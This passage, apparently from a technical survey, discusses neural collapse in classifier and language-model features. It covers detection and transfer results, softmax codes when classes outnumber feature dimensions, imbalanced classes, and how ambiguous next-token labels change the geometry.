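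| Network | Features | NC1 | Transfer error (%) | Detection error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | Ordinary network | 0.77 | 49.5 | 94.9 |
| | Encoder | 2.18 | 41.9 | 87.6 |
| | Projector | 0.39 | 66.4 | 65.1 |
| ResNet18 | Ordinary network | 1.11 | 49.4 | 97.4 |
| | Encoder | 1.76 | 47.7 | 86.2 |
| | Projector | 0.34 | 63.1 | 69.7 |
| Small vision transformer | Ordinary network | 2.47 | 52.7 | 90.2 |
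| | Encoder | 5.77 | 52.6 | 90.9 |
| | Projector | 2.75 | 63.5 | 83.2 |

Within each modified network, the projector collapsed more, detected better and transferred worse than the encoder. But the projector is also deeper, and depth may have its own effect. Across networks, more collapse did not always go with better detection. The ordinary VGG17 and ResNet18 each collapsed more than the corresponding encoder but detected unfamiliar images less well. A projector with one layer instead of two had a slightly lower NC1 value (0.38), meaning more collapse, but a detection error of 87.4%. NC1 is therefore at most one of several influences on detection. The ordinary networks are also a weak baseline, because a detector that ignored the image would have an error of 95%.

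The evidence on transfer is more consistent. Replacing only the normalisation method in the VGG17 encoder raised its NC1 value from 1.40 to 2.18 and cut the transfer error from 52.0% to 41.9%. Error on the original hundred classes was almost the same, at 12.5% and 12.6%, so a change in collapse can greatly affect accuracy on new tasks without much effect on ordinary test accuracy. These networks were trained for 100 epochs with augmentation, and their NC1 values are far above those of the 2020 networks, so the comparisons are between degrees of partial collapse.

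*MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) uses the geometry to detect unfamiliar images without retraining the network. The method measures the distance from an image's features to every class mean, scaled by the scatter within classes. If NC1 and NC2 hold roughly, a familiar image is close to one mean and about equally far from all the others, so its distances vary a lot. They vary much less for an image whose features lie near the centre of the simplex, because it is about equally far from every mean. Adding this variance to an existing score based on the nearest mean gave the best results on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet in a standard benchmark.

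The method's theory assumes that the distance from every familiar image to its own class mean is less than half the distance between any two class means. The nearest-class-mean rule would then never misclassify a familiar image, which is nearly the strong test collapse that Hui and colleagues consider infeasible. The method works even when this assumption is false, presumably because it needs only a difference in typical distances. The theory also requires d to be at least K − 1, which is not true of a vision transformer with 768 features and a thousand ImageNet classes. Kim and Yoon report that the variances of familiar and unfamiliar images separate less clearly in that case.

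## Many classes, unequal classes and language models

The theorems for balanced data assume that the feature space has at least K − 1 dimensions, that all K classes have the same number of examples, and that each input has one correct label. Large classification tasks often break one of these conditions, and language models break all three. Dropping the conditions one at a time shows which of the four properties depend on each one.

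### Too many classes for a simplex

A simplex needs K − 1 dimensions because of the rank of its inner products. If K unit vectors have cosine −1/(K−1) between every pair, their inner products form the matrix

(K/(K−1)) · (I − (1/K) 11ᵀ).

This matrix has rank K − 1, because it sends only multiples of the all-ones vector to zero. The inner products of vectors with d coordinates form a matrix of rank at most d, so d must be at least K − 1.

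The average cosine does not show whether a simplex has formed. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, points out that K centred vectors of equal length have an average pairwise cosine of −1/(K−1) in any arrangement, because they sum to zero. The 2020 measures avoid this problem by tracking the spread of the cosines and their average absolute distance from that value.

Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes*, derived the arrangement that replaces the simplex. They gave every feature vector and weight row length one, dropped the biases and divided the scores by a temperature τ. As τ goes to zero, the examples with the smallest margin dominate the cross-entropy, so the best arrangement makes the smallest margin as large as possible. For a fixed W, the largest margin a feature vector of class c can have is the distance from w_c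 to the convex hull of the other rows, the smallest convex region that contains them. The best feature vector points from the nearest point of that region towards w_c. The best W, which Jiang and colleagues call a softmax code, therefore maximises the smallest of these K distances.

With four classes in the plane (d = 2, K = 4), the softmax code is a square with weight rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The convex hull of the last three rows is a triangle whose side from (0, 1) to (0, −1) passes through the origin. The origin is the point of the triangle nearest to (1, 0), so the distance from (1, 0) to the triangle is 1, and the best feature vector for the first class is (1, 0), the same as its weight row. With this feature vector, the first class's score is 1 higher than those of its two neighbours and 2 higher than that of the opposite class. Moving the second class's weight row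 to 60 degrees from the first reduces the smallest margin to 0.71.

The square has NC1, NC3 and NC4 but not NC2, although its average cosine is exactly the −1/3 of a simplex.

| Classes and dimensions | Softmax code | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|
| K ≤ d + 1 | Simplex | K/(K−1) |
| d + 2 ≤ K ≤ 2d | Unit vectors, no two closer than 90 degrees | 1 |
| d = 2, any K | Regular polygon | 1 − cos(2π/K) |
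| Other cases | No general formula | Known only within bounds |

The bounds imply that the dimension needed for a given margin grows only logarithmically with K. When Jiang and colleagues reduced the feature dimension of a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet, test accuracy fell slowly and closely followed the best possible margin.

NC1 and NC3 need extra conditions here. In some softmax codes, a few classes are further from the rest than the smallest distance in the code. The features of such a class can move without reducing the smallest margin, so the theorem does not guarantee that they coincide. If no class has features that can move this way, NC3 holds exactly when softmax codes also solve the Tammes problem, which asks for K points on a sphere whose closest pair is as far apart as possible. Jiang and colleagues conjecture that the two problems always have the same solutions, and prove it for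 d = 2 and for K ≤ d + 1.

Jiang and colleagues tested the theory on an 18-layer ResNet with only ten features for the hundred classes of CIFAR-100. At small temperatures, the measures of NC1 and NC3 fell to zero and the smallest distance approached its best possible value. They report that networks trained with weight decay instead of fixed lengths do not produce equally long, evenly spaced features when there are relatively many classes.

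In a square, unlike in a simplex, each class has two neighbours and one opposite, so it matters which class goes where. Jiang and colleagues trained a ResNet with two features on automobiles, trucks, cats and dogs. In all five runs, cats and dogs ended up next to each other. They also fixed the classifier in each of the three possible arrangements. Test accuracy was 89.95% with cats opposite dogs, and 91.90% and 92.13% in the other two arrangements. The model with free features cannot predict which arrangement training favours, because it leaves out the images.

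### A few classes too many

The range d + 2 ≤ K ≤ 2d is called the orthoplex regime, after the shape formed by d perpendicular pairs of opposite points. Alcala, Andreeva and colleagues (2026) showed in *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* that the softmax codes in this range are exactly the sets of K unit vectors in which no pair has a positive inner product.

The proof uses Radon's theorem, which states that any d + 2 points in d dimensions can be split into two groups whose convex hulls intersect. If the hulls share a point but not the origin, the smallest distance is below 1. If they share the origin, removing any one point leaves the origin in the convex hull of the rest, so no distance exceeds 1. If two of the vectors also have a positive inner product, the line from the origin to one of them passes within a distance of less than 1 of the other. The smallest distance can therefore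 reach 1 only if all the inner products are zero or negative.

Alcala and colleagues also proved that every feature vector equals the weight row of its class in the limit of zero temperature, so NC1 and NC3 hold throughout this range. NC4 also holds because the vectors all have the same length, so only NC2 changes.

At a positive temperature, cross-entropy differs between softmax codes. Alcala and colleagues set each feature vector equal to its weight row and found that the codes with the lowest loss consist of K − d simplices in mutually perpendicular subspaces. Six classes in four dimensions can form either two triangles or a tetrahedron and a pair of opposite points. Calculating the loss for each shows that the triangles are better above a temperature of about 0.5 and the other arrangement is better below it. In general, high temperatures favour simplices of nearly equal size, and low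 temperatures favour one large simplex and several pairs.

This preference is probably too weak to matter in practice. The two candidates differ in loss by about 0.001 per example at τ = 1, and both losses are below 10⁻¹² at τ = 1/30, a value used in face recognition. The result also covers only softmax codes, so another arrangement could have a lower loss at a positive temperature.

### Classes of unequal size

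In the model with free features, the convexity argument for NC1 applies to each class separately, so NC1 holds for any class sizes, although the angles between classes depend on those sizes.

Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, credit Fang, He, Long and Su with discovering minority collapse in 2021. Fang and colleagues studied the layer-peeled model, their version of the free-features model, using equal numbers of large and small classes. This collapse occurs when the imbalance in class size is severe enough, and it makes the weight rows of the small classes identical.

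The point at which this happens follows from the gradient condition used in the proof about local minima. Suppose each small class has n_B of the N training examples. Once the small classes have merged, the part of the loss gradient that would separate them has largest singular value √n_B/N. The penalties outweigh it, and the classes stay merged, if

n_B ≤ N² λ_W λ_H.

Suppose five classes have 5,000 examples each, five classes are smaller, and the penalties are those of the earlier ten-class example, λ_W = 0.01 and λ_H = 10⁻⁵. The small classes merge when each has 64 examples or fewer, an imbalance of at least about 78 to 1. The classifier then gives the five small classes equal scores on every input.

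With vanishing penalties, the small classes do not merge, but the simplex is still distorted. Thrampoulidis and colleagues named the resulting arrangement SELI (simplex-encoded-labels interpolation) in 2022. Every example gets the same scores as in the balanced case, but the weights and features that produce them are different. Suppose two classes have a hundred times as many examples as two others. The weight rows of the two small classes then have a cosine of 0.56 instead of −1/3, while their class means have a cosine of −0.87. The weight row of a small class is 47 degrees away from its class mean, compared with 9 degrees for a large class. NC2 and NC3 therefore fail, and NC4 fails away from the training examples.

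According to Wu and Papyan, however, neural collapse still occurs with unequal classes if the weight rows are fixed as a simplex. The distortion therefore depends on the classifier being free to adapt to the class sizes.

### Several correct answers

A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the preceding text, called the context. It is a classifier with one class for every token in its vocabulary. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and Llama 3.1 about 128,000, far more than the number of features. Some tokens are much more common than others, and the same context can have several possible continuations.

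This ambiguity rules out NC1 for tokens in any model that predicts well, however long it trains. In TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, more than half of the sequences begin with "Once upon a time", and a comma follows about three quarters of the time. The network gives identical contexts identical features, so the same feature vector belongs to the class of the comma and to the classes of the other tokens that can follow. If all the features of each class coincided, these classes would have the same mean, and the classifier could not tell them apart even in contexts where only one of them makes sense.

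Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, describe the geometry that replaces the simplex in this case. They build a matrix from the training data with a row for each token and a column for each distinct context. An entry is 1 if the token follows the context and 0 otherwise. Subtracting each column's average gives a matrix S̃, with singular value decomposition S̃ = UΣVᵀ. In a model with free features, at least as many dimensions as tokens and vanishing penalties, the weights are approximately U√Σ and the features are approximately √ΣVᵀ.

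The feature vector of a context is therefore a linear function of its column in S̃. If either "cat" or "dog" can follow a context, its feature vector is the sum of the feature vectors of two other contexts, one followed only by "cat" and one only by "dog". Contexts with the same possible continuations have the same features, and NC1 holds only in this form. NC3 fails in general, because the weight rows and class means scale the singular directions differently. If every context has one continuation and all tokens are equally common, the geometry is again a simplex.

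The geometry also reflects meaning, because similar contexts share continuations. In a small dataset about organisms, the largest singular component separated plants from animals, and the next separated mammals from other animals. Zhao and Thrampoulidis proved that S̃ gives the right geometry in symmetric cases, but they rely on experiments for the others. Real models also have far fewer dimensions than vocabulary tokens.

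### Measurements on small language models

Wu and Papyan measured all four properties in 230 language models with 3.4 million to 205 million parameters, which is small by 2026 standards. They trained the models, which had 1 to 12 layers and 64 to 1,024 features, on TinyStories for one to ten epochs. The task had 29,233 classes, which averaged about 16,000 examples each with a standard deviation of more than 32,000.

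Because a simplex was impossible, they added measures of how evenly the class means spread over a sphere (hyperspherical uniformity) and how much the cosine between weight row and class mean varies across tokens (uniform duality). Across the 230 models, lower validation loss went with better values on most measures. Wu and Papyan report these shares of the variation in validation loss that each measure accounts for:

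| Property | Measure | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| NC1 | Variance relative to distance between classes | 0.92 |
| NC2, relaxed | Hyperspherical uniformity | 0.84 |
| NC3, relaxed | Uniform duality | 0.69 |
| NC4 | Agreement with nearest-mean rule | 0.89 |

The original NC2 and NC3 did not appear. The lengths of the class means became more equal in larger models, but the cosines between the means varied more. The average cosine between weight rows and class means showed no meaningful trend with model size. The classifier and the nearest-mean rule agreed on far more tokens than expected by chance, but on well under half.

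The NC1 result is weaker than it looks because the measure divides the variance within a class by the fourth power of the distance between class means, instead of the square. Doubling all the features therefore divides the measure by four without changing the geometry, and the class means grew longer in wider models and with more training. Abrahao found that the same measure had produced a false trend with model size in an earlier version of his study.

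Larger models also have lower loss for many other reasons. To control for size, Wu and Papyan trained 21 copies of a two-layer model that differed only in the order of the training data. NC4 and hyperspherical uniformity each accounted for about 0.49 of the variation in validation loss, NC3 for 0.32 and NC1 for 0.19. Because they tested seven measures, the p-value of 0.0485 for NC1 is weak evidence of an association. The other three results are stronger, but they come from one small architecture trained for a single epoch, and they do not show that collapse improves prediction.

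### Meaning before collapse

Ambiguity is less of an obstacle to collapse in long texts, because a long context almost never repeats in the training data. Each context then has only one continuation in the data, and a network trained indefinitely might collapse. Collapse would erase any similarity between contexts with different continuations, but language models do learn such similarities.

Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, studied this tension with small transformers trained on three artificial languages. In the simplest, each of 800 inputs described a colour and a shape, and the eight labels were combinations such as "red circle". They compared the similarities between feature vectors with two predictions. In one, inputs are similar if they share a colour or shape. In the other, only inputs with the same label are similar, as in a simplex.

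By epoch 30 the features closely matched the first prediction, so red circles were closer to red squares than to blue squares. Over 10,000 epochs this structure faded and the features moved towards the simplex, most clearly in the largest models. The NC1 measure fell during training in all three languages, and the NC2 measure generally fell too, especially in larger models. The second language had unequal classes, so its target was SELI instead of the simplex. In the third, which had 16 labels and a hierarchical grammar, models with 8 or 16 features kept more of the early structure than wider models.

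A simple model that adds up the vectors of its input tokens reproduced the early structure. Inputs with tokens in common share those vectors, so a gradient step that moves the features of one input also moves those of the other. The model later reached a simplex only if it rescaled every feature vector to length one. Without this step, the features kept the semantic structure.

These networks were trained on the same examples thousands of times, unlike large language models, so ordinary language-model training may have nothing like the final stage of the experiment.

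### Limits set by the context

Abrahao measured 14 pretrained models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. He took features from the layer just before the final one and grouped them by the token that came next. In 13 of the models, between 79% and 91% of the variance was among contexts followed by the same token. In GPT-2 XL, the share was 69%. A share of 79% corresponds to a trace ratio of about 3.8, and 91% to about 10, while Rupa's threshold for collapse was 0.01. There was no consistent trend with model size, so these models do not approach NC1 as they grow.

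Abrahao also proved a lower bound on scatter. Take two tokens, a and b, and consider only contexts in which one of them comes next. Let q be the probability the model gives to a instead of b, and q̄ its average. Let I be the information, in nats, that the context gives the model about this choice, and let R be the length of w_a − w_b. The average squared distance of the features from their common mean is then at least

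16 q̄(1 − q̄) I / R².

If the context affects the choice, q must vary between contexts. Because q is a logistic function of the score difference, it changes by at most 1/4 when the score difference changes by 1. The score difference must therefore vary at least four times as much as q, and it can vary only if the features do. With q̄ = 1/2, I = 0.3 and R = 2, the bound is 0.3.

The paper's title is stronger than this result. The bound concerns the scatter of both tokens' features around one common mean, and a fully collapsed classifier satisfies it by keeping the two class means apart. The bound therefore prevents a group of related tokens from merging into one point, but it is the ambiguity of contexts, not the bound, that rules out NC1 for individual tokens. The bound also leaves most of the measured scatter unexplained, since the total variance within a group of tokens showed no relation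 to this information. However, the spread of the token means within a group increased with this information in all 16 combinations of model and grouping that Abrahao tested.

Language models also differ from image classifiers in how they change during training. In the Pythia models, the share of variance between groups of related tokens rose to between 0.15 and 0.21 within the first thousand steps, then fell to between 0.05 and 0.07. In four of six model sizes, it later rose again by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8. A one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model followed a similar path. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis saw semantic structure fade in their artificial languages, but in most of these models it partly returned. This fits the view that a model needs semantic structure as long as the context leaves several continuations open.

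### Which properties survive

The table shows what the idealised models predict when one condition is missing and the other two hold.

| Missing condition | NC1 | NC2 | NC3 | NC4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least K − 1 dimensions | Holds, with possible exceptions for classes that have room to spare | Softmax code replaces the simplex | Proved for d = 2 and K ≤ 2d, conjectured beyond | Holds where NC1 and NC3 do |
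| Equal class sizes | Holds | SELI, or merged small classes | Fails | Holds on training examples until small classes merge |
| One correct label | Holds only for contexts with the same continuations | Depends on shared continuations | Fails in general | Fails in general |

NC2 is the most fragile property because the simplex is symmetric across classes, which requires both enough dimensions and equal class sizes. NC1 still holds with too few dimensions or unequal class sizes, but not with ambiguous labels. NC3 depends mainly on equal class sizes. The 2020 experiments had enough dimensions, equal class sizes and, apart from a few wrong labels, unambiguous labels, so they could not show that the properties depend on different conditions.
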